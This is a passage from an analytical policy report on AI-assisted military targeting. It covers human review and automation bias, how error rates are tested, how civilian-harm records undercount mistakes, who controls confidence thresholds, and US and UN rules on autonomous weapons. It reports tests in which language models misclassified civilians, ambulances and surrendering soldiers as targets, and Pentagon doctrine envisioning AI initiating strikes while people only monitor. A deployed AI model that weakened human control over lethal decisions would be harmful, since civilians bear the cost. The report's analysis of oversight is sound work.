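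The Israeli experiments also found that "explainable AI" features, which give reasons for the software's output, reduced the aversion. Whether this is an improvement depends on which proposals people then accept. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designers should therefore test explanations with both correct and wrong proposals.

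### Iran Air Flight 655

Human reviewers sometimes override a correct machine classification. In July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification in favour of their own wrong judgment. The ship's data showed that the airliner was climbing, yet crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

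The reviewer in the earlier examples could only remove targets from the machine's list, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* could add one. A gate could prevent this by letting a person change an admission to a hold or a dismissal, but never the reverse without new evidence. If the crew had been bound by such a rule and had treated the system's identification as a veto, they would have held fire.

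The rule would not have saved the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, because the operators and the machine agreed. Horowitz and Kahn count this as one of two Patriot accidents that year, which killed three people in all, and attribute them partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. A ship's crew could also die because of the rule if the software mistook an incoming missile for an airliner. The crew would need some way to override it in an emergency. For instance, one person could name a specific sign of attack, and a second could then read it from the display. Even that check might have exposed the mistake about the airliner's altitude.

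### How much time review takes

Reviewers can check another feature only if they have time. The table shows how the time spent on each case adds up over 1,000 proposals.

| Time per case | Total hours | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 minutes | 33 | 4 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 125 |

At 20 seconds each, one person can review 1,000 names in one shift. At ten minutes each, the same list would take 167 hours, which is enough time for 30,000 reviews of 20 seconds. This gives some idea of why a force with tens of thousands of names might end up doing very short checks.

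Software tends to increase this pressure because forces use it to save staff. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System and about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. For the same number of targets, that is about a hundredth of the staff time, so an hour of attention to each target would become 36 seconds if all the work shrank equally. Much of the saving presumably came from dispensable clerical work, but a force should find out how much came from spending less time on checks.

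At ten minutes per case, it would have taken 21 people one shift to review the roughly 1,000 targets that Central Command hit on the first day of the war with Iran. A force that can carry out that many strikes in a day can probably find 21 analysts. Giving them new information to review, such as a recent image of every site, may be much harder.

Longer reviews are worth the time only if they catch more mistakes. Suppose extending each review from 20 seconds to 10 minutes raised the detection rate from 30% to 60%. With 100 errors among 1,000 proposals, the extra 161 hours would prevent 30 mistakes, or one for about every 5.4 hours. With only 10 errors, they would prevent 3, or one for about every 54 hours. Under Wolf's reading of feasibility, a force would have to weigh that time against the civilians the reviews would protect, and 54 hours of desk work still seems reasonable to save a life.

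### Ways to improve review

Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that the most effective measures against automation bias make people engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently. The aircraft experiments did not test quotas, hidden scores, planted errors or second reviewers, so the case for each depends mostly on reasoning.

A quota can help or harm depending on what it counts. A target for approvals per day gives the reviewer a reason to overlook doubts. A minimum number of rejections is not much better, because a reviewer can meet it by rejecting cases arbitrarily, which leaves the share of mistakes unchanged. A maximum number of cases per shift is more promising. At ten minutes per case, the limit would be 48 in an eight-hour shift, and fewer with breaks. The remaining cases would wait or expire, so the limit protects civilians only if the gate doesn't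 admit unanswered cases.

Hiding the software's score makes the reviewer judge each case before seeing the machine's classification. The cadets worked in this order, though nobody compared them with a group that saw the advice first. Hiding the score achieves little if the queue contains only vehicles the software has flagged, because the reviewer still knows that each one was flagged. The queue should therefore also include vehicles that the software did not flag. This adds work, but it means the reviewer has to decide whether each vehicle is a launcher rather than just accept that it is.

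Planted errors are cases with known answers that a supervisor mixes into the queue to keep reviewers alert when the software is rarely wrong. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and reviewers trust the software so much that they catch just 10% of the errors. The 18 mistakes that remain are far fewer than the 70 in the first example, but the review has prevented only 2. Adding 50 planted errors would raise the share of wrong cases in the queue from 2% to about 7%, which might keep reviewers alert while adding only 5% to their work.

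The planted test cases need to resemble the software's real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes. They also need a lock that stops them from reaching a strike cell, because a planted case that a reviewer misses could otherwise lead to an attack.

A second reviewer helps if he notices things the first one misses. The next table shows how several review arrangements would handle the original 1,000 proposals, assuming any one reviewer can reject a proposal.

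| Arrangement | Wrong approvals | Correct approvals | Share wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One reviewer who catches 30% of errors | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |
| Two such reviewers who judge independently | 49 | 812 | 5.7% |
| Two such reviewers who always agree | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |
| One reviewer who checks a new feature and catches 60% | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |

People who share a screen may be closer to the third row than the second. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes research on flight crews who received wrong cues from an automated system. They followed the wrong cues more often than crews with a paper checklist and talked less with one another before deciding, so the automation had weakened the cross-checking that a second crew member is there to provide.

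A second reviewer should therefore work without seeing the software's score or the first reviewer's decision, and should preferably have different evidence. If a force can add either another reviewer for the same infrared image or a new image from another sensor, the new image is the better choice based on the hypothetical figures.

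## Measuring error rates before and after use

A second reviewer or an extra sensor is worth having only if it prevents mistakes, and a force has to measure whether it does. The organisers of a test know the right answers because they placed the vehicles themselves, but the conditions are artificial. Measuring errors in combat avoids that problem, but often nobody finds out what the target was.

### What a test must resemble

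An error rate measured in a test supports a threshold only for use in similar conditions. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Project Maven's software, and its accuracy can fall below 30% in desert. The article doesn't define accuracy, so the figure does not give a false discovery rate, but it is still a good reason not to use a threshold chosen from tests in Europe when operating in the desert. The sensor matters too, because a classifier that does well on sharp images from a new camera may do worse on images taken from higher up with an older camera.

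The mix of vehicles in the test is easier to correct for. Testers can use any convenient mix, provided they measure the detection rate and false positive rate and then calculate the false discovery rate for the base rate they expect in use.

Civilian behaviour is much harder to reproduce. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, consider it almost impossible to build a dataset that captures every aspect of a battlefield, including civilians who are only passing through. For example, a fleeing family's van with ladders tied to the roof might look like a launcher, and a test with empty vans in a field would never show this.

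Testers may also respond differently from real operators, partly because they know they are in a simulation, as Kwik (2025) points out in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*. Prompt wording can affect results too. Whelan and Frant (2026), in *Women, Peace and Security Frameworks Must Apply to Defense AI*, tested whether three language models considered women in 13 conflict scenarios. The models averaged 0.65 out of 1 when the prompts named the affected groups, but 0.08 when the prompts used the sparse style of field reports. The study did not cover targeting, but unusually helpful prompts could likewise make a targeting system perform better in a test than in use.

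Testing each component of a targeting system separately isn't enough. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which produced *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* with Airwars, describes these systems as chains of algorithms that feed into one another. If three algorithms are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 86% of the time. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey want tests to cover the model together with its data and displays, the operators, the command structure and the pace of work.

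Random trials cannot measure what an enemy will do on purpose. If a classifier misidentifies 1% of ordinary vans, an enemy who discovers why can build decoys that it misidentifies nearly every time. In its model practices for military testing, the American think tank CNAS (2024) therefore calls for separate tests of deliberate attacks on the data and the models.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers show a classifier *n* harmless vehicles and it makes no mistakes. If its true false positive rate is *e* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *e*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *e* that makes this chance 5%. For small error rates, it is approximately

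*e* = 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Each error raises the number of trials needed.

| Errors in the test | Trials to show a rate below 1% | Trials to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
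| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

Only harmless vehicles count towards a false positive rate. In the earlier example, a 95% threshold allowed only about one wrong flag per 2,100 harmless vehicles. Showing that a system meets this limit would take a test on about 6,300 different harmless vehicles with no wrong flags.

Testers can easily take 6,300 pictures, but pictures of the same vehicle are not independent trials. If 300 images show only 30 vehicles, and the classifier gets all the images of a vehicle right or all of them wrong, the test contains 30 trials. With no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is then about 10%, not 1%. Small groups also provide too few trials. If 15 of 300 vehicles are ambulances, a perfect result is still consistent with an 18% error rate on ambulances.

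A short test can also fail a good system. A classifier with a true false positive rate of 0.1% has about a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 300 trials. A developer whose system fails might change something and try again, which weakens the test. If ten versions each have a true error rate of 1%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them gets through 300 trials without a mistake. The final test should therefore use vehicles that the developer has never seen, and the report should state how many versions failed.

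Human reviewers are harder to measure because they can catch only the errors that occur. If 1,000 proposals contain ten errors and a reviewer catches three, the observed detection rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Planting more errors would narrow that range.

### What current evaluations leave out

Shoker, who previously led a geopolitics team at OpenAI, and Dorsey object that the companies building the leading language models set most of their own safety standards. The tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or military decision support. The companies mostly test models in controlled settings, which show little about how tired officers use them under pressure.

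Another 2026 criticism concerns protected emblems, such as the red cross and red crescent, which mark medical staff and vehicles that the law protects from attack. Just Security reports that these emblems and humanitarian logos appear to be missing from the training data of military models, or that the models treat them as background noise, and that testing does not check whether models recognise them. Outsiders can't easily confirm this, since armed forces rarely publish their training data. The omission would matter most for a system that relies on infrared, where a painted emblem may not show up. Testers would need to check whether it does before anyone set a threshold.

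Some tests from outside the armed forces fill part of this gap. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) puts language models in simulated conflicts and measures how they choose targets, including a "Civilian Target Rate". *ARMOR 2025*, from gentic.news, describes a test that found gaps in 21 commercial models using 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. But a model could answer every legal question correctly and still misclassify objects, for example by mistaking a van for a launcher.

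Vals, an independent evaluator, ran an image recognition test that comes closer to target classification. According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, Vals gave hypothetical cases to models from eight companies, and the models regularly marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as military targets. Many also marked the school in Minab as a military objective, even from satellite images taken as recently as 2025. A gate that requires a recent image would therefore not have saved the school if one of these models had interpreted the image.

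Anthropic, whose models did worst, replied that the examples clearly broke its rules and that the test measured image recognition, not how its model performs in any real military operation. The second point is fair. Vals did not test a fielded targeting system with the system's own data and reviewers, so the results do not give an error rate for one.

Healthcare IT News' *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* describes a US military programme in which more than 200 clinical staff and healthcare analysts tested three language models for summarising medical notes and giving medical advice. They found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. The exercise shows that the Pentagon can organise tests with the people who would use a system, but it has no bearing on target classification.

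The Pentagon has also reported on tools closer to targeting. Shoker and Dorsey cite its claim that an AI assistant and a "civilian environment layer" for the Maven Smart System cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified this claim. Even if it is right, it doesn't show whether staff catch more or fewer wrong entries with these tools.

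### Assessment after updates and accidents

A test result applies only to the version and use tested. An update that improves recognition of tanks may worsen recognition of buses, so the old version's 3,000 error-free trials do not establish the new version's error rate. Testers can easily rerun the old cases, but they also need new ones, because developers may have tuned the update on the old ones. Assaad and Dorsey add that people may put unchanged software to new uses, and argue that such a change calls for a new legal review. Maven, for example, began as a tool for analysing video, and operators later used it for targeting.

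Kwik proposes a wider routine called Iterative Assessment, which would continue for as long as a force uses the system. It combines repeated reviews of the system with assessment during deployment, in which users report failures, analysts look for causes, and commanders change how they use the system. He presents this as best practice and does not claim that the law already requires it.

He uses two hypothetical cases to explain why he thinks testing beforehand can't be enough. In the first, autonomous drones kill several civilians because the pattern on their traditional clothing triggers a false classification, but only from one angle. The developers had tested the drones on typical local clothing and still missed the error. In the second, officers use a chatbot to analyse targets. Under pressure, they write their requests in an urgent tone, which makes the model favour speed over accuracy.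 Neither the officers nor the engineers knew it would do this.

Kwik accepts that the first deaths in such cases may be genuine accidents, but argues that a force can often prevent the next ones. Pooling reports is an important part of this. Suppose ten platoons each have one wrong classification in a month. Each platoon might reasonably blame bad luck, but someone comparing all ten cases could notice that every victim wore the same pattern. The force could then ground the drones in that region or require a person to confirm each target until engineers have fixed the fault.

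The routine depends on the force discovering its mistakes. In Kwik's chatbot case, the officers learn of their mistakes from a non-governmental organisation's report after a month of use. Kwik also assumes that users act in good faith, but a force that prefers not to know about its errors could hold regular reviews and find nothing.

### Why combat records give the wrong rates

Suppose a system examines 1,000 vehicles, and a force strikes the 100 that pass its gate.

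| | Struck | Held or dismissed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Launchers | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Other vehicles | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The actual false discovery rate is 20%, and the false negative rate is 33%. But the force investigates a strike only if someone complains, and it acknowledges only four of the 20 mistakes, so it records a false discovery rate of 4%. It can't calculate the false negative rate because nobody checked which of the other 900 vehicles were launchers.

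The few held cases that do get resolved can also mislead. A launcher is identified when it fires, but a van that drives home remains an unknown vehicle, so commanders will hear mostly about held cases that were real targets and may conclude that the gate is too strict. To correct for this, the force could follow up a random sample of held and dismissed cases. If it checked 100 of the 900, it would expect to find four or five launchers, from which it could estimate the total of 40. It could also investigate a random sample of strikes, whether or not anyone had complained.

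A force's records of the dead are unreliable if it assumes that the people it killed were the people it aimed at. Azmat Khan's 2021 reporting, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, describes an American strike near Tokhar in Syria. The forces involved reported killing 85 fighters at three Islamic State "staging areas", but they had hit houses. After a strike near El Buur in Somalia in April 2018, US Africa Command (AFRICOM) announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later, the command admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead (The Intercept, 2019). A Pentagon investigation published by The Intercept (2023) acknowledged both deaths but found that the strike had followed standard procedures. A database that recorded only breaches of procedure would not have counted this strike as an error.

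The official total also depends on the standard of proof. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* describes a 2026 decision about reports that American strikes had killed 10 to 12 civilians in southern Somalia. AFRICOM confirmed that it had carried out strikes in the area, but found that the evidence did not meet its "preponderance" (more likely than not) standard. It did not say whether it had interviewed witnesses. That standard is reasonable for assigning responsibility in a single case, but it can badly distort a total. If ten reports each have a 40% chance of being true, all ten fail the standard, although about four are probably true.

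These practices can produce very low official figures. The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents showing that AFRICOM had tracked seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in Somalia in the first half of 2019. Publicly, AFRICOM acknowledged no civilian casualties there that year. It later admitted that a February 2019 strike had killed a father and his baby, which brought its total to four civilian deaths in at least 228 strikes, according to The War Horse. Airwars disputes that total.

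Officials now release less information to check. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. AFRICOM acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia between January and early December 2026. *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) reports that a Pentagon review counted no civilian deaths from American strikes on boats, and that some government officials called the review a "joke".

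### Project Maven in Somalia

Airwars has used its own records to try to measure the effect of targeting software. In *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), it examined alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when Project Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts from the version in The Intercept. The last row is calculated from those counts.

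| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes rose by a factor of about 2.4. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain. The fractions imply that roughly 9 of 64 strikes harmed civilians before and 31 of 153 after, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

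Airwars found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm. This helps answer claims that it did, but doesn't show that Maven caused the additional deaths. The number of American strikes that used the software is classified. According to Shabibi's article for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), as summarised by Bot Mutiny, the Trump administration had also loosened the rules shortly before Maven arrived. Strikes in part of Somalia no longer had to meet the near-certainty standard, and officers lower in the chain of command could approve them. Even without the software, those changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each.

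There is some doubt about how much the operators used Maven. Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it helpful at times, although more than half of its detections were wrong. Some of the 153 strikes in the second period therefore probably did not involve Maven.

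The study also measures civilian harm, which is different from wrong classification. A strike on a correctly identified fighter may kill a bystander, and a strike on a misidentified lorry may kill nobody if the lorry is empty.

Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the published reply contains no figures. The article includes no response from the Pentagon.

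### What a record must contain

A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. That requires a record made at the time of each decision, including decisions to hold or dismiss.

| Entry | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with their dates | Running the same case through a new version, and finding evidence that was out of date |
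| Model version | Comparing errors before and after an update |
| Score | Checking calibration |
| Threshold | Calculating what a stricter or looser setting would have admitted |
| Reviewer and decision | Measuring how many errors review catches |
| Time taken | Checking whether faster reviews miss more |
| Outcome, and how anyone knows it | Separating confirmed targets from assumed ones |

For a language model, the recorded inputs must include the exact request, or nobody could find a fault like the one in Kwik's chatbot. Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle. Shoker and Dorsey write that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. Five megabytes per target would be enough for a few images and the text entries. At that size, the records would fill about 65 gigabytes, which fits on a phone, though full video would need far more space.

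American officials have given conflicting answers about whether they can tell which strikes used AI. In February 2024, an American strike on a parked car in al-Qaim, Iraq, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing nearby. The strike was part of an operation against more than 85 targets. That month, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi's death two years later, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

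The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) quotes Dorsey's conclusion that the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments and can't trace the intelligence behind a strike. Records may also exist that the people who answered could not access. The command's own investigation reported no errors in the analysts' vetting but did not settle the question. Hehir's *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026) attributes a similar answer to the Department of War. Airwars has read hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and found that they do not examine the technology used to select the target.

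The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Project Maven, has created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products, so marking the use of AI is evidently possible. The label would be useful for measuring errors only if it stayed with the information into the strike record.

Even complete records from Somalia would have covered too few strikes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 20% in the share of strikes that harm civilians, a study would need about 600 strikes with the software and 600 without it. Airwars counted 217 strikes there in four years. Several commands would have to pool their records, which works only if they all record the same things.

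## Who sets the threshold and who may change it

A gate's measured error rate applies only at the threshold where it was measured, and more than one person can change that threshold. In his article for the Lieber Institute, Sari lists setting the threshold, the confidence a match must reach, among the tasks people perform before they launch an autonomous weapon. Article 57 binds everyone who plans or decides upon an attack, but it doesn't make any one of them responsible for the threshold.

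At least four parties can loosen a gate, and none of them has to touch the threshold to do it.

| Who | What they control | How they could loosen the gate at the same threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, the calculation of scores, the settings users can reach | Release an update that gives higher scores to the same evidence |
| Testing authority | Test conditions and the error rate it accepts | Accept results from easier conditions than those of use |
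| Commander | Rules of engagement, classes of target, number of targets requested | Ask for more targets |
| Operator | Confirmation of each case | Confirm doubtful cases more readily |

Suppose a commander requires a score of 0.95, and 95% of vehicles with that score have turned out to be rocket launchers. The developer then releases an update that finds more launchers but is overconfident, so only 85% of vehicles scoring 0.95 are launchers. The commander's order has not changed, but 15 of every 100 vehicles at that score are now harmless, up from 5. The commander could avoid this by setting a minimum probability and leaving engineers to find the matching score for each version.

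A developer may also object to a use altogether. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* describes a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, whose tools the military used in its Iran operations. Anthropic insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. Requiring a human decision can keep a person in the process, but it doesn't determine how much evidence that person needs.

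### How demand for targets lowers a threshold

In a hypothetical example, software has scored 400 vehicles, the scores are well calibrated, and a headquarters asks for a fixed number of targets. Analysts start with the highest-scoring vehicle and work down until they have enough.

| Targets requested | Lowest score admitted | Expected mistakes | Share of mistakes in the last group added |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
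| 50 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.90 | 5.5 | 8% |
| 200 | 0.80 | 20.5 | 15% |
| 400 | 0.60 | 80.5 | 30% |

The request for 400 targets is in effect an order to accept scores as low as 0.60, although nobody has edited the software or announced a new threshold. Meeting it brings eight times as many targets and more than 50 times as many mistakes.

Constant demand has the same effect once the best candidates run out. If headquarters asks for 100 targets a week and no new vehicles arrive, analysts can expect 5.5 mistakes in the first week, 15 in the second and about 60 in the third and fourth combined. In +972's disputed account of Lavender, commanders could also change the cut-off directly, though someone could at least record that decision.

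A headquarters has a practical reason to ask for a certain number of targets, because it has to match them to aircraft and munitions. It could still set the threshold first and accept a shorter list in some weeks.

Demand for speed affects the reviewers rather than the list. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites Project ASGARD, a British prototype that took part in a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. Its promoters said it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch argues that a force cannot choose a method that leaves too little time for checks and then use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping them.

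That seems right when the attacker alone chose to hurry, as when a headquarters wants an impressive total for the first day. It doesn't apply to a ship under missile attack. Other cases fall in between and are harder to judge. If enemy launchers move every ten minutes, a force that takes an hour over each one will never hit any, so it can fairly claim that the enemy forced it to hurry.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

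The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The January 2023 revision requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the 2012 version, notes in *NOTEWORTHY*, his annotated copy of the directive, that the revision kept this phrase. The phrase doesn't require a person to approve every target. A commander could exercise judgment by choosing the target profile, the area and the time, then let the weapon find the targets.

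Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Scharre calls the addition of this requirement "particularly consequential".

A confidence threshold is not on that list. If the officials approved a weapon with a threshold of 95%, lowering it to 80% would probably count as a substantial change to the weapon's algorithm. If they approved a range that included 80%, or left the choice to the user, a commander could make the same change without asking them. The approval therefore fixes the threshold only if it specifies a value.

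The directive comes closest to a numerical standard where it tasks the under secretary for research and engineering with overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Scharre expects these thresholds to help determine how reliable a weapon must be for approval. He also notes that the 2023 text requires testing to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will work as intended, which is softer than the earlier requirement to "ensure" that they did.

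The directive requires a weapon to break off or obtain more input from an operator if it can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intends. Scharre reads this to mean that the Pentagon can't field a weapon with no limits on time and geography. But those limits can still be very wide.

Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against urgent attacks don't need the senior approvals, provided they select only equipment as targets. A shipboard gun such as the Phalanx would probably qualify for this exemption. Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode are also exempt.

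The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and this exclusion appears to cover most targeting software. A classifier built into a weapon that attacks what it finds would need senior approval twice. The directive would require no senior approval if an analyst used the same classifier, at the same threshold, to propose targets for other weapons. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI still call for traceable and reliable systems, but they don't create an equivalent approval requirement.

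### The overdue revision and the new doctrine

In June 2026, a presidential national security memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to The Straits Times. The deadline passed in September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December. The 2023 directive, which excludes non-weapon systems, is therefore still the best public guide.

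A revision would have to address definitions, because whether a system is classified as a weapon determines which approvals it needs. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions, in response to disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

The military had already changed its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to fire at. It approved the new version in April without announcing it, and Bloomberg News reported the contents in June after reviewing a copy. The document is unclassified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018.

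A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning a person initiates actions. For the future, it describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

Having software initiate strikes while a person only monitors them, instead of requiring a person to initiate each one, would change the default even if the threshold stayed the same. A strike would go ahead if the person didn't respond, whereas before it would not have happened.

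Other passages of the new doctrine are more cautious. They require forces to avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and state that commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but doesn't provide them.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports a Pentagon official's response that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision resulted from a process lasting several years. The replies describe present practice, so they don't contradict the chapter, which concerns the future. They don't specify which decisions count as critical. Admitting a vehicle to a target list might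 not count, although the later decision to strike depends on it.

On the day of Bloomberg's report, the Pentagon also announced a network of AI agents to give commanders information and options faster. It said the network would not select or strike targets on its own. If that description is accurate, Directive 3000.09 would not cover the agents.

### Faster approval as a policy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also been shortening approvals for weapons. In September 2026, he signed a memo on systems that detect or shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials should complete legal reviews of these weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. They may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. An official who rejects a request has to sign an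 explanation and send it to a joint task force. (Hegseth later issued a corrected copy, as reported by Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.)

The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. This is sensible, because a base without a working defence may lose people to the next drone. The cost rule for thresholds makes the same comparison. But officials will compare the two risks fairly only if both are equally easy to act on, and ExecutiveGov mentions no signed explanation for an approval. A hurried official could reasonably conclude that approving a doubtful request is less trouble than refusing it.

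Another rule requires officials to reuse test results that a different service or agency has already accepted, so that commanders facing the same threat get approval faster. The same threat can occur in different surroundings, so officials who reuse a result from an empty desert should at least recalculate the expected mistakes for a base beside a civilian airport. The memo does not change the rules for using these systems in operations, so a commander can still set a higher threshold than the approval requires.

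The new Autonomous Warfare Command will probably add to the demand for speed. Hegseth announced it on 30 September, arguing that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Whoever leads the command could also use it to standardise thresholds and pool error records across the services, which no single unit can do.

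### Whether buyers must show evidence of human oversight

Since targeting software can fall outside the weapons directive, the rules for buying software matter more. The Pentagon buys most custom software through its Software Acquisition Pathway, which is designed for quick, repeated releases. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether this pathway requires the right evidence for software that includes AI.

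They invented two programmes, one with AI and one without, and broke each into the steps a programme office would take while planning. At each step, they checked whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support for things that matter more with AI, such as tracing a model's training data. They concentrated on the documents an office has to produce, including its testing and cybersecurity strategies.

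The process handled modular development and general cybersecurity consistently, but gave weaker or no direction on managing training data, tracing models, deciding when to retrain them and detecting a decline in performance. Guidance on human oversight appears mostly in supplemental documents, such as the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy. The core documents do not include it, so each office has to decide what to require.

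An office could therefore prepare the standard plans for a targeting system without stating who may change its threshold or how well reviewers catch its mistakes, though a careful office would include both. Retraining is a particular concern because it can change what a score of 0.95 means, and the core guidance isn't clear about when a retrained system should be tested again.

Lugo and Davis studied rules and an imaginary programme, so they did not measure what real offices do. They propose adding a branch for AI to the existing process and some material to its standard documents, which would add less delay than a separate approval system. For a targeting tool, one addition could be a page listing the approved threshold, the test behind it and who may change it.

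### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. A group of government experts worked from a "rolling text", a draft that the group's chair kept revising. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers combinations of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

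The word "identify" caused trouble because people always do some of the identifying when they define the class of target and choose the confidence that a match requires. A state might therefore claim that its weapon doesn't identify targets by itself and falls outside the text. The experts dropped the word in May 2025 and restored it in December. Sari wanted it removed again, but he also pointed to a clause that rules out much of this argument by keeping a weapon covered even if people have determined the set of possible targets or their characteristics.

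The June 2026 version contained three requirements that bear on a gate. It required human judgment and control at a level appropriate to the context and the weapon, a responsible chain of command that ensures "assessment of legal obligations by a human", and critical functions in the weapon that are adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Sari treats the third requirement as a test for delegation, under which a person may hand a verification task to a machine only if he can anticipate how the machine will perform it and account afterwards for how it did. Traceability is probably the most useful of the four qualities for a gate. A state can claim that a commander exercised judgment over almost any setting, but a duty to trace the weapon's functions would give investigators a reason to ask for the setting itself.

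The final session began on 31 August. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair later told the committee preparing the next conference that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress in the talks but was a good enough basis for starting negotiations.

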